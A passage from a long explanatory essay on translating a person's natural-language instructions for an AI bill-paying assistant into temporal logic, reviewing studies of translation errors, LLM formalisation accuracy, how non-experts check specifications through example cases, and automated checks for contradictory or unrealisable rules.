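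The goals users can express with such a form depend on what its menus contain. AutoTap's seven templates can't express "no payment until approval" as a sequence of events, but they can express "payment never happens while a bill awaits approval" if "awaits approval" is on the list of states. Someone has to program that state correctly, including when it begins and ends. The sentence on the screen stays simple because the difficult logic is in the state's definition, which the user can't see.

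Other wishes can't be entered in a form even when its menu is good. AutoTap's form can't express the rule that a red light must always change to green or yellow next. LTL can, so AutoTap also lets experts type LTL formulas directly. A form made of separate "always" and "never" rules doesn't let users set priorities, such as whether paying the rent matters more than keeping the £200 minimum balance. No menu item is suitable for "don't waste my money".

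A form also includes only the questions its designer thought of. Records of past behaviour could suggest some of the missing rules. *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, 2022) describes a tool that proposes rules based on what people have done at home. Users sometimes preferred rules that scored worse on the usual statistical measures, so the tool offers a wide range for them to choose from. In the same way, an assistant could use bank records to fill in a draft of the form.

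For everything else, the form needs a free-text box. The designer has no formula ready for what users type there, so a person or a language model has to translate it into one.

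## Translating the statement into logic

Whoever translates free text has to make the decisions that the form's designer made in advance. One sentence of the bill-payer's long rule tells the assistant not to pay a new payee's bill until the person or the sister approves it, even if neither of them ever answers. The formula from the first section still fits, if *new* now marks the arrival of such a bill and *ok* marks approval by either of them:

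always (new → ((not pay) weak until ok))

To get there, a translator makes four decisions. A mistake in any of them can still leave a grammatical formula.

### Four decisions and how each goes wrong

1. The translator picks the propositions, the basic statements that are true or false in each state. Suppose a bill arrives from a plumber (A) and then another from a stranger (B). If one *new*, one *ok* and one *pay* serve for all bills, the formula accepts the trace "new A, new B, ok A, pay B", in which approval of the plumber's bill releases the stranger's. Each bill needs its own propositions.
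2. The translator fixes how much of the sentence each operator covers, which in a formula means placing the brackets. With the brackets in the wrong place, the rule becomes always ((new → not pay) weak until ok). This forbids payment only in the state in which the bill arrives, so it accepts "new, pay, –".
3. The translator chooses the operators. The long rule also tells the assistant to ask when such a bill arrives, which in its simplest form is always (new → ask). Someone who reverses the arrow gets always (ask → new). That formula rules out needless questions, but an assistant that never asks anything satisfies it.
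4. The translator ties each name to something the system can observe, which researchers call grounding. The assistant can't observe approval itself, only a tap on a screen or a text message. If *ok* stands for "a message has come from the sister's number", her reply "Who is this plumber?" counts as approval.

In the fourth case the formula is correct and only the meaning of *ok* is wrong, so nobody can find the mistake by comparing formulas.

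### How often trained people get it wrong

Greenman and colleagues began studying such mistakes after a roboticist made an error in a short introduction to LTL during a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an American university's applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, and the researchers used the wrong answers to list likely misconceptions. They then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. The statements were short, for example that a red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first. These are the shares of wrong answers:

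| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

People made mistakes about twice as often when writing a formula as when reading one. The researchers sorted the wrong formulas from these three groups into classes, and a formula can belong to more than one class.

| Mistake | Example | Times found |
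|---|---|---|
| Leaves out or adds an "always" | "always (x → y)" for "once x holds, y holds from then on" | 64 |
| Leaves something else unsaid | "eventually (red and next always not red)" for "red is on in exactly one state" | 42 |
| Misuses "always", "eventually" or "until" | "(always x) until y" for "x until y" | 25 |
| Fits another reasonable reading of the English | "blue is off now and on later" for "blue will turn on" | 19 |
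| Puts the right condition at the wrong moment | "x and y" for "x and then y" | 17 |
| Uses the wrong connective or proposition | "x and y" for "if x then y" | 17 |
| Leaves out or adds an "eventually" | "x" for "eventually x" | 13 |
| Other | | 9 |

Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in all three groups. The example in the second row accepts a run in which the red light flashes several times before it goes out for good. Four of the researchers' answers contained mistakes of this kind, and so did a recent robotics paper. When participants translated formulas into English, many read "until" as weak until, including nine of the 11 who thought aloud.

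Greenman and colleagues make a small mistake themselves when they say that no trace can satisfy "(always red) until (not red)". A trace where red is off from the start satisfies it, because "until" holds immediately if its second part is already true.

The answers in the fourth row correctly expressed a meaning the researchers hadn't intended. All but one came from the 57 students, who answered before the researchers reworded the questions, so a small part of that group's 47% reflects the English wording rather than the students' logic. The participants also had no tool for testing a formula on examples, which a practising engineer would normally have. On the other hand, their statements were much shorter than the bill-payer's rule.

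### Coders who read the same law differently

Greenman's team knew the right answer to each question, but nobody has a list of right answers for a person's instruction or a law. The blog post *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits, using sensor data from the same hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Although "faster than the limit" is a clear condition, the programmers still had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. The bill-payer's translator must make a similar decision if a company sends the same bill twice.

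Legal training doesn't remove the problem. In an Australian experiment, three legally trained coders wrote sections of the country's Copyright Act as rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. They worked alone in the first week, then met in the second to agree on the basic terms before writing the rules separately. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) compare the results with those of their own experiment, in which two groups of four law students in Bangladesh learned a step-by-step method for writing such rules.

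| | Rules that matched as written | Rules that matched after allowing for differences of form |
|---|---|---|
| Australian coders, alone | 0% | 17% |
| Australian coders, after agreeing on terms | 1% | 39% |
| Student groups, alone | 18% | 38% |
| Student groups, with researchers monitoring them | 87% | 97% |

The Australian coders' meeting had a larger effect on the terms themselves, where exact agreement rose from 4% to 58%. But the coders still divided the text differently. In the first week, for example, one coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it in two, as a court had done.

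The researchers who monitored both groups may have steered them towards the same answers, which would inflate the students' 97%. In both experiments, coders also worked alone on the exceptions for fair dealing and had help with the sections that define copyright, so some of the improvement may come from easier text.

A translation can also match the reference version and still be wrong. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that only the courts can say authoritatively what a law means, so any reference version is itself an interpretation. For the new-payee rule, the authority is the person who stated it, and they are easier to consult than a court.

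### Valid formulas and correct ones

Language models now do much of this translation, and papers report their accuracy in two ways. A formula is valid if it follows the grammar of the logic, and correct if it means the same thing as the original sentence. Researchers usually test correctness by comparing the formula with a reference formula. For LTL, software can decide whether two formulas accept the same traces, even if they look different.

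The two rates can differ widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a purpose-built translator, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small open models with software that enforces the grammar. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, where a statement is valid if it compiles.

| | Valid | Correct | How correctness was judged |
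|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% | Equivalence to a reference formula |
| *LTLGuard*, with the model Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 38.5% | Equivalence to a reference formula |
| *Beyond Compilation*, the paper's own agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | Grading without a reference answer |

The first two systems are weak by current standards, and a larger model in *LTLGuard* reached 78.6%. But every system in *Beyond Compilation* also produced more valid statements than correct ones, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. A Lean statement can compile even if the translation dropped an assumption. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, therefore counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and keeps the original meaning.

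*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 5,900 sentences. Software generated random formulas, fixed rules turned each one into stilted English, and three language models paraphrased the result. Given a few worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula equivalent to the original for 69.0% of the sentences, and GPT-5.5 did so for 66.8%. Newer models probably do better. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some were far more complex than any rule about bills, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep.

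In a second test the sentences were instructions to a robot that moves between coloured regions, so the model also had to do the grounding. Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4% of them correctly. The later steps were much more reliable. Software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

The researchers reviewed the benchmark's paraphrases that every tested model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points. The language models that wrote the paraphrases had evidently often blurred or changed the meaning, despite instructions to preserve it.

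*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models translated most of its requirements correctly within a few attempts, especially those with a clear structure, where the trigger, the response and the period were easy to tell apart. In one requirement, the models often reversed the implication arrow. Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while the others could only listen, and the models often translated only one of these conditions. The bill-payer's sentence has a clear structure, so a current model would probably translate it correctly, but the whole rule has several parts, and a model could easily omit one.

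A score also depends on who or what marks the answers. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, used a logic that describes what several agents can achieve together. Software couldn't check whether an answer was equivalent to the reference because a correct answer might use different names, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged", so a language model judged every answer that didn't match exactly. GPT-5.4, with examples, scored 86% when the judge was Llama-3.3-70B but only 63% when it judged its own answers. Two experts checked a sample of 599 answers. Where Llama had accepted an answer that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both rejected, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times. The GPT models had usually rejected the answer because of a harmless change of name.

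Few tests use wishes that people wrote for themselves. *Automated Generation of LTL Specifications For Smart Home IoT Using Natural Language*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, reports an older one, of a translator built from grammar rules before language models became the usual method. Fifty participants wrote 481 requirements for a smart home, and ten experts judged 90.4% of the translations correct. Of the 46 failures, 16 came from vague or faulty sentences, such as a request for a "comfortable" bedroom, nine from sentences that mentioned devices the house didn't have, and 21 from sentences that relied on unstated common sense. For example, a camera told to "take a photo and send" it has to do these things in order, but the translation had them happen at once. The experts compared each formula with the sentence, so the 90.4% doesn't show how often the formula matched what the participant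 wanted.

### "Remove duplicates" and other program contracts

Translation into program contracts raises the same problem. A contract specifies what must be true before a piece of code runs and what must be true afterward (the postcondition). Languages such as Dafny and Verus let a verifier prove that the code satisfies its contract.

When asked to remove duplicates from Lahiri's list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a language model typically writes one line of code that keeps a single copy of each number. For the other reading, Lahiri gives a postcondition in two parts:

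- every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list;
- every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

The code fails this check because its result contains a 2. But the postcondition is still incomplete, since it allows 4, 3, 1, which is in the wrong order if order matters, and even 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate. A proof of this postcondition would show which reading the program follows, but would not guarantee that the resulting list has no duplicates.

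Lahiri distinguishes autoformalisation from intent formalisation, two tasks that people often confuse. Autoformalisation translates a complete text, such as a theorem, and should preserve all of it. Intent formalisation starts from an incomplete request and makes part of it checkable, beginning with the points that are easiest to misread. The result may be a few tests, a postcondition or a full specification, depending on how much reliability the user needs. "If the payee is new, check with me" calls for intent formalisation, because the sentence leaves out most of the rule. The long version produced by the questions and the rewriting is much closer to a complete text.

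Partial specifications can already be useful. Lahiri reports that in work from 2024, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the hundreds of real bugs collected from large Java projects. These included some bugs missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from program runs. In a more recent test by Ma and colleagues, roughly half of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for itself still failed an audit.

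Higher figures for Dafny often measure a task other than writing the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a success rate of about 89% for the best single model on DafnyBench, a test in which the specification already exists and the model only has to restore the hints that the verifier needs to complete the proof.

A model that sees the code as well as the request may also write a contract that describes what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) sets out to measure this danger. If the assistant's code pays before it asks, such a contract would permit that, and the proof would succeed.

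### What a single reference answer measures

Most of these scores treat one translation as right. If a sentence has several meanings, the score partly measures whether the translator happened to choose the same one as the person who wrote the reference answer. In Fischbach's survey, no sentence had a reading that more than 54% of respondents chose. If a randomly chosen respondent had written the reference answer, a translator that always chose the most popular reading would have matched it at most 54% of the time. To score much higher, it would have to learn that respondent's habits.

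Bayat's team avoided this by starting from formulas, so each sentence had a definite right answer. But a person specifying a goal doesn't start from a formula, and the test doesn't measure how a model handles a sentence whose author hasn't settled on a meaning.

Aruta and colleagues took a different approach. When a sentence has two readings, their answer includes both, and a model has to give both formulas to score. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it by working together. "My sister and I can approve payments" has the same ambiguity, since approval might take one of them or both. A model that gives both readings is more useful to a non-expert than one that guesses well, although someone still has to choose between the readings.

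A formula can also be checked without a reference translation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compares coded legal rules with records of real outcomes, such as insurers' decisions. An assistant could similarly check a formula against last year's bills. If the formula would have blocked payments that the person was happy to make, somebody should review it. The records can't test the formula on situations that have never come up, such as the first fraudulent bill.

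### Choosing a translator

It makes sense for the maker of the assistant to define *new*, *pay* and *ok* once for all customers, whoever does the translation. Engineers can then test those definitions against the bank's real data, and there are fewer places to make a mistake in each translation. The Australian coders agreed on terms far more often after discussing them, and Opus 4.7 did worse when it had to supply the grounding too.

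A human expert can ask what the person meant and may notice an absurd consequence that nobody mentioned. But experts are expensive, and the researchers in Greenman's study got more than a quarter of even short formulas wrong when they worked without tools. A single language model costs almost nothing to use and may do as well as an expert on a simple rule, though none of these studies gave people and models the same sentences. Both experts and models may choose one reading without telling the person that another exists.

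Comparing several translations can reveal some of those hidden choices. Several models translate the sentence, and software checks whether their formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, it can produce a trace that one formula accepts and another rejects. Amazon uses this kind of redundant translation in a system described in a later section. If two models each mistranslated 30% of sentences and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because models learn from similar text and an ambiguous sentence can mislead all of them in the same way. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the formal version back into English without seeing the original, and another judges whether the two English versions state the same guarantee.

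The person can also settle the disagreement. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they give different results, and shows it to the user with a proposed answer to accept or reject. Someone who wants the shared elements of two lists might see the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the proposed answer 2, 2. Rejecting it makes clear that each element should appear only once. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of the generated code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

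This method suits the bill-payer best, because the person can answer without reading any logic. If one translation requires approval before payment and another only requires asking at some point, the model can present a case: "A £900 bill arrives from a new payee. The assistant pays it and asks you afterwards. Is that all right?" The evidence for the method comes from a small group of developers judging code, rather than lay people judging rules about their own affairs. The method also raises no question when all the translations share a mistake. If every translation used a single *ok* for all bills, the person would not be asked whether approving the plumber's bill should also allow payment to the stranger. The translator therefore also needs a list of common mistakes, with a test case for each, to put to the person even when the translations agree.

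## Letting the person check the formal version

A person who can't read logic still has to accept or reject the formula that the translator produces. If they are shown an English version and asked whether that is what they meant, they may say yes even when the formula allows something they would never accept. The experiments suggest that this happens often when people have to judge a whole specification at once.

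### Reading the whole specification

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications in signal temporal logic (STL). The participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups, and 13 were familiar with formal methods.

The specifications were rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and carry it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it but loses. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

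They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%, but a more revealing baseline is approving every specification without reading it, which would have scored about 50% because half were valid.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* proposes helping non-experts with a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and with a picture of the formula as a timeline. These may well help people see what a formula requires, but the harder task in the game was probably to work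 out everything the rules allowed.

Participants also approved valid specifications more often than not, and did the same with specifications under which blue could lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who reads "the assistant asks about new payees" may likewise picture the assistant asking and then waiting, and not look for the run in which it pays first. Rejecting a good formula leads to another round of questions, whereas a wrongly approved one goes straight to the verifier.

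Participants who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 trained participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore catch few mistakes.

Researchers often describe temporal logic as "interpretable" without checking. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim, and none had tested it on anyone except its own authors. The few earlier experiments they found all involved people with some training. Vinter found that trained computer scientists often used the shortcuts of everyday reasoning when working with Z, an older specification language, especially when a specification referred to real things. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer,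 students on a specification course interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

Experts also overlook what a specification leaves out. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

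The 45% doesn't estimate how often a bill-payer would go wrong, and Siu's team don't apply it to real systems. The participants had to search all possible plans for an unfamiliar game, using specifications of 17 to 49 symbols. The new-payee formula has seven, not counting brackets, and the person knows their own bills. But the participants knew exactly what counted as winning, had practised and were paid for accuracy, none of which is true of someone who clicks "approve" on a phone.

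The bias towards approval is less likely to be a quirk of the game because Vinter also found it with the Z notation, and Siu and colleagues found it when they reanalysed data from Greenman's study of LTL. People in Greenman's study judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula, and they had more trouble with traces that didn't.

### Judging one case at a time

Greenman's participants nevertheless judged traces more accurately than Siu's judged specifications. The comparison is rough, because Greenman's participants had training and only two answers to choose from, but their task was also easier, since each question concerned a single run. The remedies that Siu and colleagues suggest include showing people example runs, and asking them to pick the right specification from several instead of judging a single one.

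Researchers rely on examples to check their own formulas too. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translated passages of a driving code that averaged 273 words, and found it slow and difficult to compare the formulas with the text. Its researchers switched to having software produce a short run that violates the formula, then judging whether the text forbids that run. If the text allows the run, the formula is wrong, but a formula that passes this check may still be wrong about other runs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that a tool for displaying example behaviours of STL formulas helped even its authors, who have backgrounds in logic.

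A single example settles little, so it matters which one the person sees. TiCoder, the tool from the previous section that shows users an input on which candidate programs differ, has a simple rule for choosing. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain it. Software runs every candidate program on every test, which pairs an input with a proposed output, and gives the test a score:

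score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

With six candidate programs, a test that three of them pass scores 1, and a test that only one passes scores 1/5. A test that all six pass scores 0, because accepting it would eliminate nothing. The user accepts or rejects the test with the highest score, or answers that the input makes no sense. The software discards every program that conflicts with the answer and can then ask about another test.

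The 15 participants in the study from the previous section all did three short tasks, each with a different version of the tool. In every task they had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct.

| What the participant did first | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the tool listed all five programs | 40% |
| Judged two tests as right or wrong | 84% |
| Supplied the right output for two tests | 64% |

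Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort, and took no longer overall.

The participants were not lay users. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the original paper lists six people from industry and nine from academia, all with Python experience. Each percentage is based on only 15 attempts. After the tests, participants still had to read three or four programs, which a lay person couldn't do. The first stage is the promising part for the bill-payer, because there people judged concrete results and rarely made mistakes.

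Participants did worse when they had to supply an output than when they judged a proposed one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them, so people don't just agree with whatever they see. But one wrong answer eliminates every correct program, so the user needs a way to skip a question.

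### Home users and faulty rules

Research on smart homes comes closer to testing non-experts. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 30 people recruited online spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated house whose "if this happens, then do that" rules almost worked. For example, one rule opened a blind when it was dark outside. Ten participants repaired the rules by hand. Another ten marked on a timeline what should or shouldn't have happened, and software proposed repairs for them to choose from. For the last ten, the software tried to infer the faults from what people did, such as closing the blind again.

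The group that marked the timeline did significantly better than the manual group on three of the five tasks, though they took about 11 minutes per task instead of five. The group that relied on the software to infer faults did significantly better than the manual group on only one task. People can't correct a gate that stays open while they are asleep, so the software had no corrections to learn from.

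Feedback about behaviour helped even people who misunderstood the rules. In the manual group, participants were confused about what "if" and "while" meant in 21 of 50 sessions, and all 21 ended in failure. Participants who marked the timeline had the same confusion in 23 sessions, but 14 of those sessions ended with a correct repair.

But the participants still had to choose a repair by reading rules, and many made mistakes. On the task with the blind, the software found the right repair, but only 50–60% of participants picked it. In 10 of the 100 sessions with software support, people rejected every correct repair. One of them thought an extra condition would make the blind open more often, when it would have stopped the blind from opening. Participants misread something on the screen in 46 of these 100 sessions, compared with one of the 50 manual ones, perhaps because they hadn't written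 the rules themselves. The software could also show what each repair would have changed in the past, but people consulted this in only nine sessions. An assistant should therefore show people these changes without waiting to be asked.

A larger survey suggests what to include in each case. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) surveyed 447 smart-home users, about 83% of whom had no background in computing. In one part, participants read a description of a suspicious pattern, such as rules that trigger each other in a loop, and were asked to pick which of four sets of rules contained it. Success ranged from 26% to 83% depending on the pattern, and guessing would give 25%. People also overrated their understanding. 58% said the pattern in which one rule sets off another was easy or very easy to understand, but only 37%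 picked the set that contained it. Experience with computing made little difference.

In another part, participants had to add a missing rule and received one of three fault reports. These are the shares who wrote a correct rule:

| What the fault report contained | Temperature task | Window task |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 62% | 19% |
| A rule is missing, and the state of the home in which it is needed | 73% | 50% |
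| The full sequence of events that leads to that state | 57% | 20% |

When a rule was missing, seeing the state alone helped significantly more than seeing the full sequence. When a rule was faulty, the type of report made no detectable difference. The bill-payer should probably see just the important moment, such as £900 about to go to a stranger, without the log of the day leading up to it.

The same survey gives a reason not to let software decide what counts as a fault. Researchers treat it as an error when two rules can fire together with opposite effects. Participants disliked this pattern more than any other, but only 41% said they would always want to avoid it.

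### How many questions it takes

Suppose several translators produce six formulas that all differ in meaning. The person needs to judge at least three cases to be sure of reaching a single formula, because two yes/no answers have only four possible combinations. Three cases are enough if they narrow the formulas from six to three, then to at most two, then to one. If each case eliminates only one formula, the person needs five.

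People also make mistakes. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

The software can ask about each distinction three times and take the majority answer. The majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The chance that all three majorities are right is then 0.972³, or about 92%. The benefit of repetition depends on how accurate the person is to begin with:

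| Accuracy of each answer | Three questions, each asked once | Each asked three times, with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 72% |
| 90% | 73% | 92% |
| 95% | 86% | 98% |

The person may find nine questions tedious, but the third in each group is needed only if the first two answers disagree. At 90% accuracy, the person would answer between six and seven questions on average.

The 92% is probably too optimistic. Someone who hears the same question three times will tend to repeat the same answer, so the software should vary the payee and the amount. This guards against slips, such as misreading £90 as £900, but it doesn't help someone who thinks a payment marked "sent" can still be cancelled, because they will make the same mistake each time. The 90% is also only an assumption, since none of these studies measured how accurately lay people judge cases about their own rules.

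Even perfect answers can't find a meaning that none of the candidates has. Take the six readings of "If the payee is new, check with me", none of which restricts payment. The first case is a run in which the assistant asks about a bill from a familiar payee. In the second, it asks about a new payee's bill one state after the bill arrives, and in the third it asks several states later. If the person accepts all three, only one reading is left:

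always (new → eventually ask)

All the answers were right, but the person still has no protection against a payment without approval.

Fakhoury and colleagues measured the same kind of limit for programs. They had GPT-4-turbo write 100 candidate programs for each of 427 short problems, and simulated a user who answered every question without mistakes. The top-ranked program was correct for 70% of the problems before any questions, 81% after one question and 83% after five. For 13% of the problems, none of the 100 candidates was correct, so more questions could not have raised the figure above 87%.

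### Widening the set of candidates

Software can reduce this risk by listing formulas systematically instead of relying on a few translations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) starts with every formula up to a given size, sometimes more than five million. The user labels ten traces as acceptable or not, and the software discards the formulas that conflict with the labels. It then repeatedly compares its current best guess with another remaining formula and asks the user to label a trace that only one of them accepts. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the software drops one.

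Roy and Huang prove that this finds the right meaning, if the list contains it, with at most one fewer question than there are distinct meanings. In their tests it needed far fewer, and identified all 36 formulas with an average of about 16 labels when any trace was allowed and 12 or 13 when traces had to be possible in a simulated world. Both figures include the first ten labels.

The person labelling the traces was also simulated and never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave a study with human users to future work. The list can also leave out the right formula. If its vocabulary contains only *new* and *ask*, for example, no formula in it can restrict payment. Formula size is another limit. Written in Roy and Huang's operators, the new-payee formula has nine parts, while the largest formula they tested had seven. Listing every formula up to size nine took over a minute and more than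 three gigabytes of memory.

They also found that random examples are a poor substitute for chosen ones, which matters when reviewing any formula. In the simulated worlds, a faster version of the method, which compared only a few rivals, returned the wrong formula in 135 runs. Sixty random traces exposed the mistake in only three of those runs, because the wrong formulas that went undetected disagreed with the right ones on at most 0.2% of random traces. An assistant that shows the person a sample of last month's payments has the same problem.

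The other finding is about letting users explain what was wrong with a trace, for example that something required was missing. Misleading explanations did no harm when the software used them only to decide which rival formula to compare next, but when it used them to exclude formulas, they cut the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%. An assistant should therefore use the person's explanations to choose its next question, but not to rule anything out.

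The person can also choose which cases to check. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a system that lets people without training in logic fill in a form to specify which behaviour of an AI agent they want to see. Its designers based the form on questions that participants in pilot studies had typed freely. With a similar form, the bill-payer could ask whether the assistant can ever pay someone they haven't approved, and software could search for an example among the runs that the formula allows. This would expose the missing restriction on payment even if every candidate lacked it.

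### A review procedure for the bill-payer

The following procedure combines these findings, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Collect candidates.** Several models translate the rule. The software adds versions with common mistakes, such as a single *ok* for all bills, and at least one strict version that forbids payment before approval.
2. **Choose a case.** The software looks for a run that could really happen and that divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible.
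3. **Describe it briefly.** "A plumber and a roofer you have never paid send bills for £150 and £900. You approve the plumber's bill, and the assistant pays both. Is that all right?" The person can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". "Not sure" eliminates nothing and leads to a question about what the person wants.
4. **Include cases that should fail.** Some cases break a rule that the person has already stated clearly, such as a payment without a reply from anyone. If the person approves one, they have either changed their mind or stopped paying attention, and the software should find out which before it uses their other answers.
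5. **Repeat each distinction.** The software asks again with a different payee and amount, preferably later in the conversation, and a third time if the two answers disagree.
6. **Let the person attack the rule.** "What is the worst thing the assistant could do with a new payee?" The software searches the runs that the surviving formula allows for an example. If it finds one, the candidates were all wrong and the translation has to start again.
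7. **Show the English version last.** The person may notice something odd in it, but a "yes" at this stage is weak evidence, because people tend to approve what they read.
8. **Keep the answers.** Each judged case becomes a test that the software can run again whenever somebody changes the rule. If the new version gives a different result, the person sees that case again before the change takes effect.

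## Testing the specification by machine

By the end of the review, the person has accepted a formula and judged a set of cases. Software can then search for faults without asking them anything more, because some specifications are wrong whatever the person meant. The rules may contradict each other, demand something no assistant could do, never apply, or allow almost anything. Amazon's tool for company policies, which the next section covers, runs some checks of this kind.

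### Rules that contradict each other

To check for contradictions, a solver searches for one trace that satisfies all the properties. If it finds none, it can remove properties one at a time to find which ones conflict.

However, finding one trace that satisfies every rule doesn't show that the rules are compatible in every situation. The flatmates' three rules are to pay the rent on time, keep at least £200 in the account, and allow no extra contributions. If the account holds £900 and rent of £650 is due, an assistant can follow all three, so the solver reports no contradiction. But in a month when the account holds £700, paying the rent would leave only £50, and the rules clash. A better check looks for situations like this.

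*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checks rules written in restricted English for conflicts. One such rule requires a robot that helps patients dress to start within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. A rule about privacy can then conflict with a claustrophobic patient's wish to keep the curtains open. The tool also looks for redundant rules, rules so strict that the system can't do its job, and rules that still permit something their writers were worried about.

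Teams that included lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and engineers used the tool on 233 rules in nine case studies. The rules contained 62 issues, or about one for every four rules, although this count includes redundant rules, which may do little harm. Many team members resemble the non-expert principal because they knew their own field but not logic.

People usually notice when the rules for the assistant contradict each other, because no assistant can pass verification. A contradiction in W, the assumptions about the world, is more dangerous because anything follows logically from a contradiction, so a verifier can prove any requirement. The solver should therefore also check W separately for contradictions.

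### Rules that no assistant can keep

Suppose the person wants every new payee to get their money eventually, but also wants to approve each payment first:

always (new → eventually pay)

always (new → ((not pay) weak until ok))

The trace "new, ok, pay, –" satisfies both formulas, so they don't contradict each other. But if the person never answers, the assistant has to break one of them. A specification is realisable if some system can satisfy it whatever the environment does, so this one is unrealisable. The version with plain "until" is also unrealisable, because it requires an approval that the assistant can't control.

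Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, base their definition on "viable" states, from which a system need never get stuck:

Viable(s) = ∀i. A(s, i) ⇒ ∃s′. G(s, i, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)

Here *s* is a state, *i* an input from the environment, A the assumptions about inputs, and G the rules for the next state *s′*. A state is viable if, for every input the assumptions allow, the system has a permitted next state that is also viable. The specification is realisable if at least one permitted starting state is viable.

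Software can't follow every run forever, so it works with runs of a fixed length. It checks that after any permitted run of that length, the system can respond to any input with another permitted step. It checks this first for runs that begin in a starting state, and then for runs that begin in any state. If both checks succeed, the specification is realisable. If a run from a starting state gets stuck, the software returns that run. This can be a false alarm, because a better system might have avoided getting stuck, but Gacek and colleagues found no false alarms in their case studies.

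They decided to add this check after a classroom exercise. Six teams of four graduate students specified the software for a microwave oven, and all six proved that the oven as a whole met three safety requirements. But only one team had written rules for the oven's parts that anyone could implement. One of the other teams wrote rules that required the remaining time both to fall and to stay the same when the oven was cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody was pressing a button.

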